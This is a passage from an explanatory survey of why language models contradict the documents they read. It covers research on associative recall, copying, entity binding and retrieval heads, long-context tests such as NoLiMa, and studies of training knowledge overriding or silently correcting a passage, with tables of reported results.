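In *associative recall*, a model reads a list of pairs and has to give the partner of one symbol, which is the task the LSTM never learned in Yuxuan Liu's tests. Researchers also test whether a model can copy a string exactly, and whether it can keep each attribute with the right person or object, which they call *binding*. In the flip-flop task only the latest bit matters, but here the model may need any part of the input. Each task resembles a different way of contradicting a document:

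| Task | Input | Correct answer | Similar error in a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall | `A 4 B 3 C 6 B ?` | `3` | Giving Tuesday's opening hours for Wednesday |
| Copying | `b a d a c`, then a signal to repeat it | `b a d a c` | Changing a digit in an invoice number |
| Binding | Alice is the treasurer. Bob is the secretary. What is Bob's job? | Secretary | Swapping two people's job titles |

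### Looking up a value by its key

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) traced a weakness of real language models to associative recall. They trained 17 models on the Pile, a large collection of text. Some used attention, and others used gated convolutions, which need less computation on long inputs. A convolution combines earlier tokens with weights that depend on how far back each token is, regardless of its content. A gate then multiplies the result by numbers computed from the input.

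They compared the models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They also separately scored the tokens that completed a repeat of a two-token phrase from earlier in the text, such as "Rice" in a second mention of "Tim Rice". They excluded phrases that were common in the training data, because a model could have memorised them.

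| Model | All tokens | Repeated phrases | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 125 million parameters | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena (gated convolution), 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV (usually described as recurrent), 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |

The repeated phrases made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the gated convolutions. Hyena and RWKV predicted the other tokens slightly better than attention did. Increasing model size did not close the gap on repeated phrases. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on these phrases, while a Hyena model 20 times as large had 3.43.

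This was surprising, because gated convolutions had already passed synthetic tests of associative recall. Those tests asked a single question, always in the same place, and used fewer than 50 different symbols. Ordinary text requires several lookups at varying distances, so Arora and colleagues designed a version with several questions:

`A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?`

The correct answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. With a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, two-layer attention networks solved this task at every length from 64 to 512, using only 64 numbers to represent each token. The gated convolutions got above 90% only when they used at least as many numbers per token as the input had symbols. The older test was too easy to reveal this difference, which mattered in real text.

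### Copying a string

A Transformer can copy a string by repeated lookup. Suppose the original is `b a d a c` and the model has written `b a d a` so far. If it looks up the last letter, `a`, in the original, it finds two matches, one followed by `d` and the other by `c`. If it looks up the last two letters, `d a`, it finds only one match, followed by the correct next letter, `c`.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that a two-layer Transformer can copy in this way, and that it fails no more often than some run of $n$ symbols occurs twice in the string. For a random string of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of size $D$, the chance of such a repeat is below

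$$\frac{L^2}{D^n}.$$

With 300 random letters and runs of five, this is less than 1%.

A recurrent model with a fixed-size memory has to store the whole string before it starts to copy. If two strings leave its memory in the same state, it will write the same copy for both, and at least one copy will be wrong. Storing 300 random letters takes about 1,410 bits. Many real models have much more memory than that, so the theory alone doesn't show that they will fail at this length.

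Jelassi and colleagues trained Transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of letters. They also tested the largest LSTM they could get to train, which had 40 million parameters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory model, and the LSTM never learned to copy strings of that length.

Mamba and an LSTM were trained to copy strings of up to 50 symbols, and their accuracy fell to zero almost immediately on longer ones. The accuracy of Transformers declined more gradually, though those with rotary encoding did much worse than those with some other ways of representing position. One Transformer design stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 symbols. Some of its attention heads could see only the last few tokens, and others could see the whole input without position information. Threshold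 Relative Attention later also copied strings much longer than those it was trained on.

The Transformers' errors are consistent with the lookup method. When the researchers repeated a run of letters elsewhere in the string, accuracy fell only when the run was at least five letters long. A model that looks up the last five letters would find both copies and might continue from the wrong one. A contract that repeats a clause with a different amount could cause a similar mistake.

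In another task, the model received a string and a short key from it, and had to write the symbols that followed the key. The order of the two inputs mattered a great deal. When the key came after the string, Transformers handled longer strings much better than the fixed-memory models did. When the key came first, the fixed-memory models were perfect on longer strings and beat some of the Transformers. They could store the key and then keep only the symbols that followed it in the string, which takes little memory.

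These differences also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of Transformers, with Mamba models trained on the same data. They gave each model a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion). The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text in general. The largest models of the two families did about equally well on questions about short, real paragraphs, but Mamba's scores fell faster as the paragraphs got longer.

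### Why the ranking of architectures depends on the task

An LSTM learned the flip-flop task perfectly while Transformers made errors, but Transformers do better at recall and copying. In a phone book, only one entry has the right name, so attention doesn't have to pick the latest of several equal matches, as it does in the flip-flop task. A model with a fixed-size memory, such as an LSTM, has to store every entry because any of them could be requested, whereas the flip-flop task only requires it to store one bit.

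A result on one of these tasks therefore can't show which architecture is more faithful to documents. Many documents require both abilities. With a price list that has later amendments, for example, a model must find the right product and then use its latest price.

Arora and colleagues built a hybrid model by adding three attention layers to a model of about 350 million parameters that otherwise used simple gated convolutions. Its perplexity fell from 11.01 to 8.59, below the 9.44 of a model that used attention throughout. Perplexity still fell to 9.54 when the added layers applied attention only to tokens that repeated earlier ones, but applying it to randomly chosen tokens didn't help.

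To find out which layers do the lookup in hybrid models, Michalak and Abreu (2025, *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*) disabled attention in two of them, RecurrentGemma and Jamba. Accuracy at retrieving a fact from the context fell to 0%. Keeping 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. They concluded that retrieval in these models depends exclusively on attention.

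Later work on other hybrids shows that this does not hold in general. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studied models with one ordinary attention layer for every few layers of linear attention, a variant that needs less compute and has a fixed-size memory. Recent open models such as Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H have this design. Removing only the earliest linear layer cut retrieval accuracy to 5% or less, even with all the ordinary attention layers intact. Some linear layers determine which entry the attention layers retrieve, and replacing their memory with that from another input redirected the lookup. *The Key Handoff* (2026) found that in Nemotron-H, another hybrid, part of the lookup on one task happened after the last attention layer and depended on Mamba layers. This was no longer the case when the task used room numbers instead of words for locations.

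### What links a name to its attribute

A binding task describes several people or objects of the same kind, and the model has to track which attribute belongs to each. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B short texts about two people. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in.

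They studied the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each token in each layer. To find out what the activations at one token contribute, they swapped them between inputs:

1. They ran the model on one text and saved its activations.
2. They ran it on a second text with different names and countries.
3. They replaced the activations at one token of the first text, such as "France", with those from the matching place in the second.
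4. They asked a question about the first text and checked whether the answer had changed.

If the second text had "Italy" in place of "France", the model would answer "Rome" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob. The activations at a country's token therefore contained both the country and something that linked it to a person. That link was not simply the token's position, because changing the position information had little effect on the answers.

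Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a label to both members of a pair. For a country $a$ in pair $k$, the activations would be

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

where $f_A(a)$ represents the country and $b_A(k)$ is the label. Names have labels of their own, and the model answers a question by finding the country whose label matches the name's. By averaging over many texts, the researchers estimated the difference between the labels of the first and second pairs. They then used this difference to exchange the labels without changing the names or countries. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the original text:

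| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' labels | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Random changes of the same size to the countries | 98% | 100% |

Exchanging one set of labels made the model swap the two people's cities almost every time, and exchanging both sets restored the right answers. Exchanging only one set therefore produces a contradiction like the swapped job titles, even though the activations still contain both names and both countries. In a related experiment, labels that were too similar reduced accuracy to about 50%, so a model that assigned similar labels to two people might confuse them without any intervention.

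The labels worked in many tasks and more reliably in larger models, but one question-answering task used a different mechanism. The texts were also very short, with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found three kinds of signal, and designed pairs of inputs in which each signal would lead to a different answer:

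- The original input pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves.
- The other input pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves.

They took the activations at the last token of the other input, just before the model retrieves its answer, and put them into the original. The answer then depends on what those activations specify:

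| Signal | What it specifies | Answer from the original input |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" itself | Pie |

The reflexive signal is useful because a Transformer processes text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later. The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea", then follow it back to answer "Who loves tea?"

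With 20 groups, the positional signal almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups. In the middle, it determined only about 20% of answers, and many others came from groups close to the position it specified. Its influence on the middle groups weakened as the list grew from 3 groups to 20. The lexical and reflexive signals were more precise and compensated for much of the positional signal's weakness. A statistical model that combined all three signals predicted the language model's answers with 95% agreement, compared with 44% for one using position alone.

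These percentages come from tests in which the researchers made the signals disagree, so they are not error rates. In ordinary text the signals all point to the same answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues aligned two of the signals, the model consistently chose the right item, and in one set of tests an unmodified model answered 98% of questions correctly. But a vague positional signal could cause an error if the other signals were weak too. When the researchers added up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became even vaguer. They suggest this may explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

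Errors are easier to see on longer lists of unrelated pairs. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of word-number pairs, such as "scallops:84", and asked for the number paired with one of the words. With 20 pairs, the model got 14.4% of the answers wrong.

### Heads that copy from the context

Bick and colleagues also removed single attention heads from the model. One, a "gather" head, collects the information in a segment of text, such as one answer option, at the segment's last token. In the next layer, an "aggregate" head picks out the segment that answers the question. With 20 pairs, removing the gather head reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head reduced it to 62%. The aggregate head mattered more as the list grew.

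The same heads affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because the model has to find the letter of the option it has chosen. In a shortened version of Llama, removing either head lowered the score from 66% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Its scores on tests that don't require letters hardly changed. Bick and colleagues found the same two-step method in recurrent models. However, a study from about the same time, which used small models trained on synthetic tasks, found that Transformers and recurrent models retrieve information differently. Bick and colleagues warn that mechanisms found in synthetic setups may not carry over to language models in general.

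Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for such heads more systematically with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They inserted a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and asked a question about it. A head copied a token if it gave its largest attention weight to a token in the needle and the model wrote that same token next. The head's retrieval score was

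$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|},$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied. A head that copied 9 tokens of a 10-token needle would score 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a *retrieval head* if its average was above 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads passed, and between 45% and 73% never copied anything.

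Next they switched off the retrieval heads and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. Switching off the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50%, while switching off random heads made much less difference. One needle was the statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With only some retrieval heads off, a model's answer might include the sandwich but not the park. With all of them off, the answer was the Golden Gate Bridge, which contradicts the text.

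Newer models give similar results on needle tests. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that switching off 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 lowered accuracy from 100% to 0%, and switching off 58 in Qwen2.5 lowered it from 100% to 58%. Switching off the same numbers of random heads had no effect. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles both text and images, the heads identified at different text lengths only partly overlapped, but switching off those identified at 8,000 tokens still cut text retrieval at over 100,000 tokens to 9.1%.

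The effect on answers about ordinary documents is smaller. Wu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B questions about recent news articles, whose contents it could not have learned in training. Switching off retrieval heads reduced its score by 9.2% or 23.1%, depending on the setting, and random heads made no significant difference. But in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), switching off 15 retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B did no more harm on average than switching off 15 random ones:

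| Heads switched off | General knowledge (MMLU-ProX) | Questions about passages (MLQA) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 17.5 |
| 15 random heads | 33.3 | 16.3 |
| 15 retrieval heads | 33.3 | 16.4 |

Fifteen heads may be too few, since other heads can partly compensate. A fixed list may also miss some of the heads that matter. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that the heads doing the copying change from one output token to the next, and that switching off the heads active at each step harmed performance much more than switching off the same number from a fixed list.

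Switching heads off shows that a model depends on them, but not that they cause its ordinary mistakes. Wu and colleagues found some evidence on this in errors that models made with every head working. When a model copied irrelevant text from the haystack, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong place. When it made up an answer, they attended mostly to the first token of the input, which usually contains little information. The first kind of error resembles attention settling on the wrong write instruction in a flip-flop string.

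### What happens when the question and the answer share no words

A needle test can be easy because the question often repeats words from the needle, which gives attention a strong match. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes almost all of these shared words. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

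Models answered such questions well in short texts. GPT-4o scored 99.3%, so it had the necessary facts. In texts of 32,000 tokens its score fell to 69.7%, and 11 models in *NoLiMa* scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. Reasoning before answering did not solve the problem. On the ten hardest pairs of questions and needles, Adobe Research reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B fell from 99.9% on short texts to 20.7% on the longest.

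*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) provides newer results for two small open models. It also tested them on a more conventional question-answering task at the same lengths:

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, question answering | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
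| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, question answering | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

Judged only by their question-answering scores, both models seem to cope well with long texts. Adjusting how position affects attention for each question raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000, so part of the difficulty is finding the relevant text. These models are much weaker than the leading models of 2026, whose scores could be far higher. NoLiMa counts all wrong answers, including failures to name anyone, so its scores don't measure how often models contradict the text.

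The easy test can also lead researchers to the wrong heads. Wu and colleagues' method looks for heads that attend to the same word the model writes. In NoLiMa, a head may attend to a building's name and make the name "Yuki" more likely, so the method would miss that head. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) instead measures how much each head's output raises the score of the correct answer, and how much of that increase comes from the needle. In Qwen3-8B, only two of the top ten heads by this measure were also in the top ten by Wu and colleagues' method.

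They then disabled different sets of 50 heads in Qwen3-8B and measured how closely its NoLiMa answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Disabling the heads they had identified lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling those from the copying test lowered it only to 0.292. With random heads disabled, the score was between 0.358 and 0.402.

To test whether removing any heads that support the right answer would make that answer less likely, Gema and colleagues also removed heads that supported it just as strongly but drew on text outside the needle. This had almost no effect. Removing the heads they had identified left arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts intact, but it reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages.

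## When knowledge from training overrides the context

A model can find the right passage and still give an answer it learned in training. Information stored in a model's parameters is called *parametric knowledge*, and a passage that contradicts it creates a *knowledge conflict*.

### Replacing a fact in the passage

To isolate the effect of memory, researchers replace a fact in a passage with a false one and ask about it. They can then compare the result with a passage about invented people or places, where the model has nothing to remember. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, give the example in the first two rows below. The third row adds an illustrative version with invented countries:

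| Version | Passage | Question | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. | Who did the US fight in World War I? | Germany | Germany |
| False | The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. | Who did the US fight in World War I? | Taiwan | Germany |
| Invented | Velmora declared war on Ostrand on April 6, 1917. | Who did Velmora fight? | Ostrand | None |

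In the true version, reading and remembering both lead to "Germany", so a correct answer doesn't show which the model did. In the false version, "Germany" isn't in the passage, so a model that answers "Germany" can't have copied it from the wrong place in the text. If the same model answers "Ostrand" in the invented version, it can evidently read a sentence of this form, and memory is the likely cause of its error about Taiwan.

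Longpre and colleagues automated this replacement, known as *entity substitution*. Their program finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, and replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another of the same type. They tested T5, an early language model that they had trained to answer questions from passages, and kept only the questions it got right with the original text. They then measured how often it gave the original answer ($p_o$) and the substitute ($p_s$), and combined these into a memorization ratio:

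$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

A model that gave the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% of the time and another answer the rest of the time would have a ratio of 0.29.

The model trained on Natural Questions, a set of general questions, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the model trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. Both also gave many answers that were neither the original nor the substitute. They gave the original most often on questions from their own training data, so the highest rates partly reflect memorized answers to those exact questions. The memorization ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

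Adding passages with substituted answers to the training data reduced these errors to negligible levels. It also improved answers on a different dataset by 4% to 7%. As with the rare flip-flop strings, the models did much better once their training included the missing cases.

### Weaker effects in recent models

More recent experiments found much less overriding. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to write the same facts as sentences. Some lists were true, some were made false by swapping in other real names and dates, and some used invented names and dates. The language model Kimi K3 rated the faithfulness of each result from 1 to 5. On matched lists, the average was 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for invented ones and 4.44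 for false ones.

Even this difference of 0.05 may come from the judge, Kimi K3. Compared with human annotators, it was too generous by 0.35 points when the facts were true and by 0.16 when they were false. With another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the difference between true and false facts was 0.18, but that judge agreed less well with the annotators.

The models probably didn't know many of these facts, and they can't override a passage with something they never learned, so the small effect doesn't show that memory rarely matters. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to classify each list as true, false or invented, the best model was right 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Where a model did know a fact, that knowledge sometimes clearly conflicted with the list. For example, one list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620,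 despite an instruction to preserve every value.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects that models would almost certainly know. They wrote 12 questions for each introduction and made ten versions of it with invented names, dates and numbers. They kept the relationships between these details intact, so casualties still added up to the stated total and events stayed in order.

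All nine models did worse on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost 7 points both on these reasoning questions and on questions whose answer the text states directly. But when the models failed, they rarely gave the real-world answer.

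This result has at least two possible explanations. In the original articles, memory and text agree, so a model may have answered some questions correctly from memory and could no longer do so when the names changed. Unfamiliar names may also be harder to process. Invented entities are therefore an imperfect control, because they remove the conflict with training but can introduce a new difficulty.

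### When a model corrects its source

Suppose a teacher asks a language model to summarize a student's essay that calls Confucius "a US philosopher of the Civil War period". If the summary describes him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, it is true but contradicts the essay. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 1,000 Wikipedia texts.

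They replaced names in two ways. In one, they added noise to a name's numerical representation in BERT, an older language model, and used the nearest word in BERT's vocabulary. In the other, they asked a language model for a plausible substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. They counted an output as a correction if it contained the original name but not the replacement.

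The table gives the results for summaries. The last column leaves out replaced names that the summary did not mention in either form, which were the large majority:

| Model | Replacement | Kept | Original restored | Both appeared | Restored, as a share of names mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearest word | 10.7% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | Plausible substitute | 18.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 10% |
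| Llama 3.1 8B | Nearest word | 18.0% | 4.8% | 1.1% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plausible substitute | 25.3% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Nearest word | 29.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Plausible substitute | 29.4% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 5% |

When GPT-4o mentioned a name that had been replaced in the text with the nearest word, it restored the original about a third of the time without saying so. Larger models generally did this more often, perhaps because they recognise more of the facts. Restoration was less common when the substitute was plausible, which suggests that odd replacements are easier to recognise as mistakes. The rest of the text can also reveal the original name. For example, if an article about "Isaac Newton" goes on to discuss general relativity, a reader can infer that the original name was Einstein. Some corrections may therefore rely on both knowledge from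 training and careful reading.

Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o restored 11.8% of replaced names in the first quarter of a text and only 1.0% in the last quarter. Much of this difference arises because summaries mention early names more often. Among the names mentioned in the summaries, the share restored fell only by about half, from 41% to 21%.

They then added an instruction that began "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text," which cut corrections by about half for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A similar instruction made almost no difference for Kochelka and colleagues, but their original prompt already included an instruction to use only the facts provided. An explicit request seems to help most when the original task, such as "Summarize the given text," leaves open what to do about mistakes.

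### Whether a correction is an error

Fidelity to the source matters most when someone needs to know what a document contains. A teacher can't mark a mistake that a summary has removed, and a lawyer who relies on a corrected witness statement may miss a contradiction in the testimony. If the correction is silent, the reader can't tell that anything was changed. The correction may also be wrong, because the model's knowledge ends when its training does. A model that learned the previous director's name, for example, could wrongly "correct" a new document that reports a change of director.

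A model that repeats a document's false claim without comment can mislead a user who wants the facts. If a medical leaflet gives a dangerous dose, a warning would serve a patient better than a faithful summary. Whether the model should follow the document or the facts therefore depends on the user's purpose, and Liu, Gangal and colleagues' definition of hallucination allows either policy.

A model can often report a text accurately and still flag its mistake by keeping the two claims separate, as in "The essay calls Confucius a US philosopher, but he was Chinese." Li and colleagues count outputs that contain both the original and the replacement name separately from silent corrections, though not all of these outputs are clear warnings. In one of their examples, a text calls Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world, and the output corrects this to "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro". In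 others, the model treats the two names as different people or places. When the task is to summarize a document, a silent correction should count as an error, but an attributed statement followed by a correction should not.

### Familiar associations and stated conditions

General patterns learned in training can also interfere, even when no specific fact is false or outdated. If someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive, many models recommend walking. People usually walk such distances, but this person needs to bring the car to have it washed.

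*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrapQA, a benchmark built around such conflicts. One part has 500 everyday questions, each with two options. In one question, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer over or walk there without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 (without reasoning) 36.4%. These errors resemble intrinsic hallucinations because the deciding condition is in the prompt, although it takes a step of inference to see the contradiction.

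The larger part has 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists. Hu and colleagues compared the profiles of 9,090 scientists and chose the most similar pairs. Gemini then wrote a description that fit both people and added a fact that ruled one out. For example, one question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lectureship and became a foreign member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

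Each model answered once with only the two names and once with both people's profiles in the prompt. In separate conversations, it also answered whether each scientist had won the prize. The last column shows how many of its names-only errors occurred even though it had both of these facts right:

| Model | Reasoning | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Names-only errors with both facts right |
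|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

A model can therefore state a fact correctly and still fail to use it in a comparison. However, the names-only errors are not intrinsic hallucinations, because the prompt doesn't contain the fact that decides between the scientists. When the prompt did contain the facts, nearly all the errors disappeared. In this test at least, knowledge from training seldom overrode explicit information in a short context. Gemini's low error rates call for some caution, because Gemini helped write the questions.

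Hu and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between a common association and the one the prompt requires. If $\pi_s$ and $\pi_*$ are how often the shortcut and the correct association occur in training, their theorem says roughly that

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*}.$$

The theorem implies that if training data linked short distances with walking 20 times as often as it linked car washes with driving, a model would be at least about 20 times as likely to recommend walking as driving. But it assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two options, which excludes most of the influence context could have. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger evidence in the prompt can reverse the result.

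Their data also show that models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which rules out a simple preference for famous names. More specific associations, such as those between a person and an award, might still explain the errors, but the researchers couldn't measure how often these associations occur in the models' training data.

### Information that is present but does not decide the answer

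In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked why models can follow a rule given in the prompt or inferred from examples there (*in-context learning*) but fail to stick to evidence in the same prompt. Their term "out-of-context hallucination" covers both contradictions and unsupported additions. They found that a network can represent information without that information controlling its output.

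The researchers compared prompts that differed only in one piece of evidence, such as the same passage with the year given as 2024 or 2029. To check that the network represented this difference, they measured how it changed the activations at the end of the prompt, then added that change to the run with the altered evidence. This restored the original answer in 81% of cases on average. Adding a change from an unrelated kind of content restored it in only 21%.

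To affect the answer, the evidence has to reach the point where the model chooses a token. Attention adds up information from all earlier tokens, so Chen and colleagues could isolate the part that came from the evidence. Let $\Delta B_\ell$ be the difference in this part between the two prompts at layer $\ell$, and $g_\ell$ the sensitivity of a token's log-probability to changes there. The effect on the log-probability is then approximately

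$$\delta \approx \sum_{\ell} \lVert g_\ell \rVert \, \lVert \Delta B_\ell \rVert \cos\theta_\ell,$$

where $\theta_\ell$ is the angle between the two vectors. For the evidence to have a substantial effect through this route, two conditions must hold:

- The contribution must be large enough, which requires both a sizeable difference and a layer where that difference can still affect the output. In the models tested, the product was largest in the middle to late layers.
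- The contributions must add up in one direction, because positive and negative terms cancel.

Suppose a wrong year starts with a log-probability 1.0 higher than that of "2024", and three layers then raise the log-probability of "2024" by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If nothing else changes, the total increase of 1.5 makes "2024" more likely than the wrong year. If the middle layer instead lowers the log-probability of "2024" by 0.5, the total increase is only 0.5, and the wrong year remains more likely even though every layer carried information about the evidence.

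Chen and colleagues used RAGTruth, the collection of human-labelled hallucinations, to test whether these contributions affect real errors. They had the models continue responses from just before a hallucinated fact. The models chose the supported fact about 62% of the time with the evidence contribution intact, but only 8% to 14% of the time without it.

They then took cases where a model still chose wrongly and added more of the evidence contribution. For comparison, they added a random vector of the same size:

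| Strength added | Supported token chosen | With a random vector | Supported fact stated | With a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 41% | 28% |
| 4 | 33% | 5% | 58% | 25% |
| 16 | 33% | 3% | 61% | 25% |

Some responses stated the supported fact without the intervention, because a response can do so even if its next token is not the right one. The intervention corrected some errors but did not fix most of the token choices. Before the intervention, the wrong token was typically about 220 times as likely as the right one (a log-probability difference of 5.4).

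In another test, the models received two passages that disagreed, one of them marked as the primary source. Qwen2.5-7B favoured the primary source's answer in 28% of cases, barely more than the 26% when the prompt contained neither claim. The source still influenced the model's choice, although it did not reliably determine it. Weakening the source's contribution changed the chosen token in 23% of cases, compared with 3% for a control.

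These experiments measure support from the evidence but don't identify what opposes it. The wrong token may come from knowledge learned in training, another part of the passage or the wording of the response so far. The influences of memory and context may also be hard to trace to fixed parts of a network. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that the ParaConflict benchmark's developers found that attention heads favouring memory and heads favouring context can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

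### Telling override from failed retrieval

A remembered answer doesn't prove that memory overrode the passage. The model may have failed to retrieve the answer from the passage and fallen back on memory, as when a model with its retrieval heads switched off recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich named in the text. In terms of Chen and colleagues' analysis, failed retrieval weakens the support for the right answer, while override gives a wrong answer a lead that normal support can't overcome.

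Pairing a false passage with an invented one of the same length and structure helps to separate them:

| Invented version | False version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Remembered real-world answer | Override |
| Wrong item from the passage | Wrong item from the passage | Failed retrieval |
| Wrong item from the passage | Remembered real-world answer | Failed retrieval, with memory filling the gap |
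| Wrong | Correct | Difficulty with unfamiliar names |

A single pair could come out any of these ways by chance, so the test needs many pairs. It can also vary the amount of surrounding text. Adding similar but irrelevant entries to a passage about an invented subject should increase retrieval errors but not override errors, because the model has no prior knowledge of the subject that could override the text. In a passage about a real subject, the added entries could increase both, because weaker support from the text makes the model more likely to give a remembered answer.

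The results only partly fit these predictions. Flip-flop errors show that retrieval can fail without any world knowledge. Kochelka and colleagues found that faithfulness generally fell as the lists of facts grew longer, but longer lists also give a model more chances to make a mistake. Tighidet and colleagues' models did worse with invented entities and seldom gave the real-world answer, so simple override can't explain most of those failures.

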